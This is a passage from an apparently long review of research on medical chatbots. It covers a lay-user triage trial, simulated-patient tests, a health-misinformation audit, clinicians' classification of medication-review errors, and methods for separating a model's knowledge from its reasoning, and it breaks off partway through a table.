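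In seven of the 16 conversations, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the participant never gave the missing details. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them. Andrew Bean told the *Times* that chatbots should do the same and that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question.

Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model less opportunity to suggest other causes. One withheld information to test the model's suggestions. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Two others gave too much weight to a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number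 in the same conversation.

The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model. This range may be slightly too high, because it is based on a list of conditions that GPT-4o extracted from the replies, and a passing mention could count. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained a relevant condition, so at most about half of the mentions can have led to a correct answer. It was therefore more common for participants to leave out a relevant condition the chatbot had mentioned than for the chatbot to mention none.

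One reason is that the models mixed correct suggestions with irrelevant ones. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two participants said they had judged the chatbot much as they would a person, for instance by how confident it seemed.

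Laypeople also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones in *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), which asked ten laypeople and five physicians to rate replies to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the laypeople rated the three chatbots about equally well. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate. The lay sample was small and mostly young, but the result fits the Oxford trial's findings.

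### Why missing knowledge does not explain the gap

Participants used the same models that had named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The models' stored knowledge was the same in both tests, but the descriptions they received differed, as did who gave the final answer. The comparison resembles the oracle condition from legal tests, except that the researchers supplied the facts of the case instead of the rule. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models had the medical knowledge but people struggled to get useful advice from them.

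Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg objected in heise online that saying the models did better "alone" is somewhat misleading, because experts had probably written the queries. She is right that a real patient doesn't have a doctor's summary to paste into a chatbot. But the participants had the same scenario in front of them, so the comparison shows how much worse the results were when they had to put it into their own words and interpret the reply.

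Even with the full scenario and no user involved, the models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time. They may not have known the rules for when a British patient should use each service, or they may have known them and misapplied them. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested to the *Times*, The Star's source, that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports and see few of the open-ended decisions that doctors learn from experience. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because nobody repeated the test after giving the models the relevant guidance.

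The models' scores on exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. They also found little correlation between the two sets of scores, but this is weaker evidence because some conditions had very few questions. Subarachnoid haemorrhage had only ten, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

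*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical benchmarks skip the hard work of defining the medical problem, because they use exam questions that already state it clearly. Patients have vague worries that they may play down or misinterpret, and someone has to turn these into a clear problem before a model can solve it.

### Simulated users

Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the patient instead. Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients would have predicted their results with real participants. They prompted GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted each of the three models about each scenario ten times, 300 conversations in total, and answered the same two questions as the participants.

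The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than the real participants. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people given the same scenario make different choices, so a simulation that always produces the same result can't show how many of them would choose the wrong level of care.

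The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. If it had worked perfectly, people would have scored 10 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. Instead, they scored only 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care and no higher on the conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they are far from the ideal.

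GPT-4o probably knew too much medicine to simulate a typical patient. Telling it to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, so it may still have mentioned the important symptoms and recognised the best suggestion in the reply. A different model or a better prompt might produce a more realistic patient. DLawBench's simulated clients, for instance, withhold facts until the lawyer asks about them. But finding out whether a simulation behaves like real users requires comparing the two, as this trial did.

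Real patients would also differ from the trial's participants, who earned £2.25 and had no symptoms. Someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts and doesn't have to find that detail in a text, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type much. These differences could make real conversations better or worse than those in the trial.

### An audit with leading questions

In another widely reported study, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five publicly available chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) in February 2025. They published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026), two experts rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic.

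An answer was classed as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all of which attract misinformation. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports that one question asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, so a chatbot that answered with an amount would accept a false premise.

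Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Many of these questions asked for a list, which gives a chatbot more opportunities to include something dubious. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and refused to answer only twice. None provided a fully accurate list of references. A developer could use these findings about how chatbots respond under pressure to decide what to fix.

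The audit doesn't measure how often chatbots give bad health advice in general. If chatbots gave problematic answers to half of leading questions and a tenth of ordinary ones, and one question in ten were leading, only 14% of all answers would be problematic. Tiller and colleagues accept that their approach may have overstated the problem. The sample of 50 questions is also small. If the chatbots tended to fail on the same questions, the standard error of the 49.6% would be about 7 percentage points, rather than the 3 that 250 separate questions would give.

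Draelos and colleagues found lower rates when they tested four chatbots on questions from patients seeking medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of problematic answers in their study ranged from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama), and that between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe. The earlier study may have used a different definition of a problematic answer, so the difference in rates isn't a precise measure of the effect of leading questions.

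The audit also assessed only the chatbot's answers, since nobody had to act on them. The Oxford trial measured what people decided and compared this with what they would have decided without a chatbot, so it can estimate whether access to one helps, but not how often the medical statements in the replies were false. It also provides little evidence about people who ask for general information instead of advice on symptoms.

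### Do the results apply to newer models?

Both studies tested models that are now old. OpenAI told the *Times* that it had phased out the version of ChatGPT used in the Oxford trial and that its successors make far fewer errors, including in potentially urgent situations. It also said that current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. GPT-5.5 Instant, which did well in OpenAI's June 2026 comparison with physicians, is also available to free users, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

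More follow-up questions should help fill in what users leave out, and a model that asked how the headache began might have sent the first participant to hospital. But a sixfold increase could still leave most conversations without a question. If the old model asked a question in 5% of conversations, the new one would do so in only 30%. Questions also do less to solve the trial's larger problem, that people didn't adopt correct suggestions. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), GPT-5 models also hedge more. That may be more honest, but a longer list of possibilities could make it harder for users to pick the right one.

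Independent evidence on newer products is mixed. In a test at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, failed to escalate more than half of the emergencies (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*). It was also more likely to play down a problem if friends or relatives had done so, according to Digital Health Insights. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how the product is designed to work.

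A Google chatbot did better with real patients. It took medical histories from 98 people at one hospital while physicians watched, and the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The chatbot asked the questions, so patients didn't have to know in advance what was important. But Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no comparison group and so can't show whether the patients made better decisions than they would have without the chatbot.

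Repeating the Oxford design with current models would be the best test of OpenAI's reply. The closest study so far is a Chinese trial, listed in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. The trial randomly assigned people to use DeepSeek or a search engine and also recorded their first guess without help. Once published, the results should show whether a chatbot improves on that guess.

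Capital Medical University in Beijing plans a trial that will give some participants three minutes of training before they use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI, according to Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. If such brief training helps substantially, people could get better advice from the models they already have.

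## Clinicians' judgements of why a model erred

A doctor can usually see what is wrong with an incorrect answer. Some research teams also sort a model's errors by cause. Two reviews of this kind from December 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether medical models mainly lack knowledge or fail to apply it.

### Medication reviews on real patient records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b on the records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. OpenAI released this open model, which has 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. The task was a structured medication review, in which a clinician goes through all of a patient's medicines and decides what to stop, start or change. The model worked without consulting outside sources and received each record as a dated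 list of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. The records did not include doctors' free-text notes, which often explain why a patient takes a drug.

The researchers chose 300 patients and deliberately included many at high risk. A third of them matched a known warning sign of unsafe prescribing, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer. The researchers then excluded 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. One clinician with expertise in medication safety read each record next to the model's output. The clinician marked each issue the model had raised as right or wrong, noted any it had missed, and judged the action it proposed.

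The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model had flagged all of them. It also correctly raised no issue for 59 of the other 71 patients. But it got all the issues right in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct action in 71 of those 121. Its output was therefore fully correct for 130 patients, or 46.9%.

Even that figure may be too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before reaching a verdict. When Normand and colleagues ran the model again, its answers often changed for patients it had not flagged the first time. From these changes, they calculated that a new run would match the clinician's yes-or-no verdicts about 88% of the time. The run that the clinician saw matched 95.7% of them, which suggests that the model's output sometimes influenced the clinician's verdict.

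### Five categories of failure

The researchers read the faulty outputs and grouped the errors as they went. They counted 178 failures in 148 patients.

| Category | Failures | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in uncertainty | 51 | Acting without getting the information the case needs, or missing a danger | Pausing methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages it |
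| Protocol vs patient gap | 49 | Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | Starting calcium and vitamin D for a 90-year-old in palliative care |
| Protocol vs practice gap | 30 | Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | Urgently starting insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes who must already be getting it from a hospital |
| Coherent but factually incorrect | 25 | Arguing sensibly from a false fact | Stating that the painkiller Zapain contains tramadol, when it contains codeine and paracetamol |
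| Process blindness | 23 | Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

Only the 25 factual errors, 14% of the total, count as knowledge failures in this scheme. Normand and colleagues call the other 86% failures of contextual reasoning. A clinician judged that 92% of the failures would cause at most mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it.

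The one failure with potentially severe consequences involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. She had recently started verapamil, which can be dangerous in heart failure. The model flagged the danger and recommended stopping the drug immediately. The clinician objected that verapamil was controlling her heart rate, so before stopping it a doctor should find out why she was taking it, consider a safer drug and talk to a specialist. The researchers classed the error as overconfidence.

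The prompt may have contributed to this error. It asked for specific actions and ruled out specialist referrals that didn't say what should happen next. It also gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a correct intervention, though for a patient taking a different combination of drugs. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their demand for decisive action may have caused some of the overconfidence. The model acted too early in 42 of the 51 overconfidence cases, so this category partly measures how the model responds to such instructions.

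In the second case, an 80-year-old woman had heart disease, kidney disease and frailty, and her record listed a 69% risk of death. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs. The model treated each missing drug as an oversight and recommended restarting all four. The clinician judged that stopping them was appropriate care near the end of life.

This is one of the clearest application failures in the study, because the prompt included the rule that missing preventive drugs do not require action in patients who are very frail or have a limited life expectancy.

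### How many failures came from missing knowledge?

The 14% depends heavily on how the researchers defined their categories. It excludes 30 failures about British practice, which they attribute to "a gap in base knowledge" because few training texts explain how British doctors prescribe. Including these, missing knowledge would account for 55 of the 178 failures, or 31%.

Other failures could come from missing knowledge or failed recall. In nine of the overconfidence cases, the model missed a danger, such as methotrexate taken without folic acid. In four of the process cases, it recommended abruptly stopping a drug that patients need to reduce gradually. Counting these 13 as knowledge failures would raise that group's share to 38%. Contextual reasoning failures would still outnumber them, but the ratio would fall from about 6:1 to 1.6:1.

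The researchers also put similar errors in different categories. The model recommended reducing a 68-year-old man's dose of the blood thinner apixaban because of his kidney function, although the guideline also requires the patient to be over 80 or to weigh under 60 kg. The researchers classed this as applying a threshold too rigidly, which is a type of contextual reasoning error. When the model gave the maximum dose of citalopram for people over 45 as 20 mg instead of 40 mg, they classed it as a factual error. In both cases, the model may simply have had the wrong rule.

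The errors about Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, are easier to interpret. The model misidentified it as clopidogrel in one patient's case, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. A model that had learned one false fact would probably have repeated it, so the different answers suggest guessing, caused by missing knowledge or a recall failure.

### The figure of 64% to 72%

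Normand and colleagues argue that their result fits earlier work, citing *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that 64% to 72% of medical hallucinations come from reasoning failures instead of knowledge gaps. A revised abstract of that paper attributes the figure to physician audits, but the original abstract does not include it. The abstract alone does not show how the physicians separated the two causes, so the figure adds little support to the NHS result.

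The first version describes physicians reviewing models' answers about case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. The physicians highlighted hallucinations and chose each one's type and level of risk from a menu. In one example, a model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the findings in the emergency department.

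The model was given the case report, so missing medical knowledge can't explain that error. If the 64% to 72% figure comes from tasks like these, it partly reflects the choice of tasks. Kim and colleagues also define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates, so the term covers many errors besides invented facts.

### Doctors who blamed missing knowledge

Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, named limited medical knowledge as their model's main problem. They had trained the model, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, on worked answers to medical exam questions in English, Italian and Spanish, with facts drawn from Wikipedia.

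In the study by Ferrazzi and colleagues, two doctors first looked at 20 questions the model had got wrong and identified three sources of error: poor use of the information in the question, missing medical facts, and faulty logic. Eleven doctors then checked another 75 answers for these problems, one doctor per answer. The paper does not report how many answers had each problem, so its conclusion is hard to compare with the NHS percentages.

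One of their examples does look like a knowledge error. Twenty days after risky sex, a man has inflamed joints, red eyes, sores on his penis and a scaly rash that extends to his palms and soles. The correct answer is Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis that can follow an infection. The model chose secondary syphilis and wrote that Reiter's syndrome does not typically cause such a rash or sores, though both are classic signs of it. Even this could be a recall failure. The researchers could have tested for that by asking the model separately for the signs of Reiter's syndrome.

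### Why the two reviews disagree

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Ferrazzi and colleagues write that the model overemphasised isolated details, did not take in the patient's full history and had difficulty applying standard diagnostic protocols. They treat these problems as signs of limited medical knowledge, whereas Normand and colleagues would probably have counted most of them as failures of contextual reasoning.

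The tasks also lead to different errors. An exam question gives all the necessary facts and often depends on a single piece of medical knowledge, so a model can't err by acting before it has gathered more information, which was the problem in at least 42 of the NHS failures. Patients in the NHS database averaged about 1,000 recorded events each, so a model reviewing their medicines had many more chances to misjudge which facts mattered.

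Model size is another plausible explanation, because a model with 8 billion parameters can store less than one with 120 billion. But an experiment by Ferrazzi and colleagues suggests that small models lack more than knowledge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on exam questions and answers, and it scored 51.6% on average. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples raised this to 54.3%, and basing the reasoning on Wikipedia raised it by a similar amount, to 56.7%.

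A better test of the effect of model size would compare small and large models on the same questions, using the same error categories. One benchmark does this, but it uses a language model to assign the causes of the errors.

### When a model names the cause

For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases in English and Chinese from websites where verified physicians discuss cases or answer patients' questions. They add new cases every week to limit contamination. A language model turns each physician's advice into a rubric, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. In the February 2026 results, GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, with 39.2%.

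For six of the models, the researchers also took the 100 lowest-scoring cases and gave GPT-4.1 the question, the physician's advice and the model's answer. GPT-4.1 wrote a sentence on why the model had failed in each case, and the researchers grouped these explanations into types. The table shows the four main types and how much each model's score rose in a separate test when it could use retrieved medical texts.

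| Model | Ignored patient details | Applied guidelines too rigidly | Reasoned poorly | Lacked knowledge | Gain from retrieval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 28 | 13 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Baichuan M3 | 41 | 29 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45 | 32 | 14 | 11 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 43 | 23 | 9 | 11 | 3.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40 | 22 | 10 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 | 28 | 36 | 17 | 6.8 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that leading models have the necessary facts but struggle to fit them to the patient. The results for gpt-oss-120b, the model that Normand and colleagues tested, look strikingly similar to theirs. Knowledge gaps and hallucinations together made up 17 of its 123 labels, or 14%. (The labels add up to more than 100 for this model and for Qwen3-14B, so some of their cases must have had several.)

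The labels only weakly support the idea that small models fail mainly because they lack knowledge. At 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B was the smallest of the six models and had the most knowledge gaps, but it had twice as many reasoning failures as knowledge gaps.

The retrieval test gives some reason to doubt the labels. On cases from January 2026, access to medical texts raised Qwen3-14B's score from 8.7% to 15.5%, while GPT-5.2 barely improved. GLM-4.5 gained 4.3 points, although GPT-4.1 had attributed none of GLM-4.5's 100 worst answers to a lack of knowledge. The two analyses used different cases, so both could be right. But if the labels reliably identified missing knowledge, GLM-4.5 would probably have gained less from retrieval than gpt-oss-120b did.

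Yan and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions from these results. In their error analysis, they identify the use of patient details as the main bottleneck, but in their introduction they say the gains from retrieval confirm that failures come from knowledge gaps.

Two physicians graded 50 cases to check the benchmark. GPT-4.1's grading had a macro F1 of 0.76 against theirs, compared with 0.89 between the two physicians. Yan and colleagues report no similar check of the labels for why the models erred. Their instructions to GPT-4.1 may also have influenced these labels. The sample explanation described a model that identified a disease but did not account for the patient's pregnancy, which is an example of ignoring patient details, the most common label for all six models.

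### What a reviewer cannot see

A reviewer who sees only the model's output will notice missing knowledge most easily when it leads to a false statement. If a model doesn't know that a drug is risky for people with kidney disease, it may recommend the drug without mentioning the patient's kidneys, which looks to a reviewer like ignoring the patient's details. Suppose missing knowledge causes 40% of a model's failures, but only a third of those contain a false statement. A reviewer who relied on false statements to identify missing knowledge would attribute about 13% of the failures to it.

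An error can also have more than one cause, and a scheme that allows only one cause per error would leave out the others. In an Italian question from Ferrazzi and colleagues, a man who fell two metres onto his feet has tingling in his thigh and abnormal sensations in both feet. The model chose to sit him up to examine his neck. The doctor who reviewed the answer found a knowledge error, because the model focused on the neck without considering the full neurological examination. The doctor also found a logical error, because sitting the man up could worsen a spinal injury.

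Ferrazzi and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning is not a faithful account of how it reached its answer, so reading it does not settle why the model erred. In the case of Reiter's syndrome, the model may have favoured syphilis from the start and then written the false statement to rule out the alternative. The false statement would then be a result of the error rather than its cause.

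Researchers can find out how much these problems matter by having several reviewers assign causes independently and comparing their labels. Normand and colleagues did not measure agreement between raters, Ferrazzi and colleagues had one doctor review each answer, and Yan and colleagues report agreement only on the quality of the cases, the rubrics and the grading. Experts checked the error classes in *LexAgentHallu*, but most of those classes describe what is wrong with an answer, not why the model got it wrong.

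Agreement on causes may well be low. DeLucia and colleagues found that when a model judge and a clinician both considered an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission only about a quarter of the time. The clinician in the NHS study also disagreed with established warning signs of unsafe prescribing in 22 of 73 patients, so experts may differ even on whether the model erred.

Two careful reviewers could disagree about why the model erred in the case of another NHS patient. A 56-year-old woman took a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet of perindopril, a blood pressure drug, every morning. The model called this duplicate prescribing and recommended a single 6 mg tablet. Normand and colleagues classified the error as one about British practice, because doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose. Another reviewer could call it a factual error, because no 6 mg tablet exists.

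A third possible label is application failure, because the prompt had explained that doctors often prescribe a drug twice when no single tablet provides the right dose. Running the case again in the oracle condition, with a list of the available perindopril tablets in the prompt, would have helped narrow down the cause.

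## Experiments that try to separate knowledge from reasoning

A reviewer who sees only a wrong answer has to infer its cause. Some researchers have tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. They have sorted questions by which of the two they test, scored the steps of an answer, compared quick answers with reasoned ones, and tested whether a model has stored a fact it fails to state. Most of this work uses medical exam questions or trivia, and little of it concerns law.

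### Sorting questions

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, divided the questions in 11 medical benchmarks into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy ones. A knowledge-heavy question asks for a fact, such as which element causes blind staggers, a disease of livestock. A reasoning-heavy question usually describes a patient. In one, a mechanic repairing a tractor becomes short of breath, and he is sweating and wheezing and has contracted pupils. The model has to name the best treatment. The signs fit poisoning by an organophosphate pesticide, which is treated with atropine.

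The researchers trained a small biomedical language model, PubMedBERT, to classify questions as testing knowledge or reasoning, using expert labels from the MedXpertQA benchmark. On 100 held-out questions, half of each type, the classifier matched 81% of the labels (Cohen's kappa 0.62). A medical expert who labelled the same questions matched 79% (kappa 0.58), and a formula that used only the number of words matched 72%. The classifier therefore matches the labels about as well as an expert does, but the distinction between the two types is not clear-cut.

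The classifier labelled 32.8% of the 12,609 questions as reasoning-heavy. The share was 65% in MedQA, 98% in MedBullets and only 8.5% in MedMCQA, which supplies a third of all the questions. If each benchmark counted equally, the overall share would be 41%. If the classifier mislabelled 19% of the questions of each type, the true share would be about 22%. But in MedXpertQA it found fewer reasoning-heavy questions than the experts had (68% compared with 76%), which suggests that it undercounts them.

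The table shows the scores on each part and the results when the researchers began the model's answer with a wrong option and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue.

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Knowledge-heavy, wrong opening | Reasoning-heavy, wrong opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 72.1% | 59.7% |
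| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 53.6% | 62.9% | 48.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 56.9% | 44.8% | 50.1% | 35.3% |
| MedReason-8B | 54.9% | 41.2% | 28.1% | 16.8% |

Every model did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions, by 8 to 15 points. However, the two groups draw on different mixes of benchmarks. MedXpertQA, which is very hard, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. Even among the knowledge-heavy questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 93.2% correctly in MedQA but only 37.5% in MedXpertQA.

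We can adjust for this by reweighting the knowledge-heavy scores to match the reasoning-heavy group's mix of benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1's knowledge-heavy average then falls from 75.3% to about 66%, close to its 64.3% on the reasoning-heavy questions. GPT-4o's adjusted average is about 63%, compared with 58.5% on the reasoning-heavy questions. These figures are rough because each of the two MedBullets versions has only seven knowledge-heavy questions. Still, most of the gap seems to come from harder benchmarks rather than from the need to reason.

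The wrong openings provide clearer evidence of a reasoning problem. They lowered MedReason-8B's overall score from 50.4% to 24.4% but hardly changed o4-mini's. Missing knowledge can't explain MedReason-8B's drop, because the model had answered many of the same questions correctly without the wrong opening.

Training results also cast doubt on how separate the two abilities are. When Thapa and colleagues trained one model further on hard reasoning-heavy questions, its score rose by 3.1 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 1.9 points on reasoning-heavy ones. Training on hard knowledge-heavy questions had nearly the same effect, with gains of 2.2 and 1.6 points.

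The main weakness of sorting is that it labels questions rather than errors. A model that gets the mechanic's treatment wrong may have recognised the poisoning but never learned the antidote. Another may answer correctly because it has memorised the question.

### Scoring the steps of an answer

The method in *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) scores the written reasoning that leads to an answer. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into t steps, picks out the medical claim in each one, and compares it with passages from medical textbooks. If cᵢ is 1 when the claim in step i agrees with the textbooks and 0 when it does not, the Knowledge Index is

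KI = (1/t) Σᵢ cᵢ.

For Information Gain, a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the question and the first i steps and assigns a probability Pᵢ to the correct answer. The researchers convert this into perplexity, PPLᵢ = Pᵢ^(−1/N), where N is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and higher values mean more doubt. Information Gain is the average drop in perplexity per step:

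ΔI = (1/t) Σᵢ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ).

Suppose a model answers the question about the mechanic in three steps, and "atropine" is a single token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Claim correct | Probability of "atropine" | Perplexity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | | 0.10 | 10 | |
| The signs suggest organophosphate poisoning | Yes | 0.25 | 4 | 6 |
| Organophosphates block acetylcholine receptors | No | 0.20 | 5 | −1 |
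| Atropine counteracts the poison's effects | Yes | 0.80 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The second claim is false because these poisons block the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. The Knowledge Index is 2/3, or 0.67, and Information Gain is (6 − 1 + 3.75)/3 = 2.92.

The example also shows that Information Gain penalizes long answers, even if the reasoning is equally good. The intermediate perplexities cancel out when we add up the drops, so the average is (10 − 1.25)/3, which depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. If the model had spread the same content over four steps, its score would have fallen to 2.19.

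It isn't a pure measure of reasoning either, because the last step in the example raises the probability mainly by naming the drug, which requires knowledge.

The researchers applied both measures to versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on five medical benchmarks. On four of the five, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain. The difference was largest on PubMedQA, where the correlations were 0.90 and 0.47, while on MedQA both were above 0.9. The researchers conclude that most medical benchmarks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

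That may be right, but the comparison covered only a handful of versions. With six versions, for example, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.96. The length penalty could also have weakened the correlation for Information Gain.

Another result suggests that the Knowledge Index doesn't measure the knowledge a model has stored. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers, raised the index from 49.7 to 60.2, although it adds little new knowledge. The researchers explain that the model learned to avoid lines of reasoning that contained false claims. In one case, a patient had lost hearing after chemotherapy. The version trained without reinforcement learning blamed carboplatin and described its mechanism incorrectly. The version trained with reinforcement learning correctly chose cisplatin, though it may have learned nothing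 new about either drug.

The researchers suggest that the method could work for legal answers that identify the issue, state the rule, apply it and draw a conclusion. A grader would need to check whether the model had stated the rule correctly, whether the rule was in force and whether it applied to the case.

### Comparing quick answers with reasoned ones

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, asked 15 models the same multiple-choice questions twice. For the quick answer, the model could give only a letter. For the other, it reasoned first. The researchers treat quick accuracy as a measure of knowledge and the change in accuracy as the contribution of reasoning:

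gain = reasoned accuracy − quick accuracy = errors corrected − errors introduced.

Both terms on the right are shares of all the questions. If reasoning corrects 12 of 100 answers and makes 8 correct answers wrong, the gain is 4 percentage points. The next table shows six of the models on MMLU, a general benchmark of about 14,000 questions, with their gains in two of its fields.

| Model | Quick accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Overall gain | Gain in law | Gain in biology and medicine |
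|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 13.8 | 17.7 | −3.9 | −6.9 | −6.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3% | 15.9 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Phi 14B | 78.1% | 10.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 6.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 12.2 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.3 | −2.4 | −0.4 |

For QwQ, the paper gives 10.0 for both errors corrected and errors introduced, which contradicts the model's gain of 7.9. The values in the table follow from the correction and error rates that the paper also reports.

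Averaged over the 15 models, the gain was 19.0 points in mathematics, 0.5 in biology and medicine, −0.9 in law, −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science. Nine models had negative gains in law, and eight had negative gains in biology and medicine. On MedQA, which the researchers tested separately, gains ranged from −8.5 to 14.3 points.

Many of the changes in law scores are small. If reasoning changed whether the answer was right on a quarter of the roughly 1,760 law questions, each gain would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. About half of the 15 gains could then be due to chance.

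Yang and colleagues argue that models err in fields such as law because they lack knowledge, which reasoning cannot supply, and that reasoning adds noise. But a model may also give a wrong quick answer because it fails to recall something it knows, or because a long legal question requires some reasoning that it cannot do when it answers with a single letter.

Longer reasoning can also be a sign that a question is hard. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, 2025) tested models on arguing from American precedents and found that they consistently used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. QwQ's answers on MMLU followed the same pattern, averaging 1,538 tokens when wrong and 1,050 when right. Harder questions probably lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes, so these figures do not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

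### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

Calderon and colleagues test individual facts instead of whole questions. In one example, the fact is the name of the bassist in the Scottish band Love and Money. The model receives the start of the band's Wikipedia article, up to just before the name. In one task it continues the text, and in another it answers a direct question after the same passage. The passage recreates the context in which the model probably learned the name.

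The model gives eight responses to each task. If c of them are correct and w are wrong, the task's grade is g = c/(c + w). Calderon and colleagues count the fact as stored if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks. They don't let the model reason before answering, because it might work out the answer from other facts.

The fact counts as known only if the model meets the same threshold on four questions asked without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and the other two name him and ask for the band. The model answers all four once without reasoning and once with it. The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

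| Profile | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
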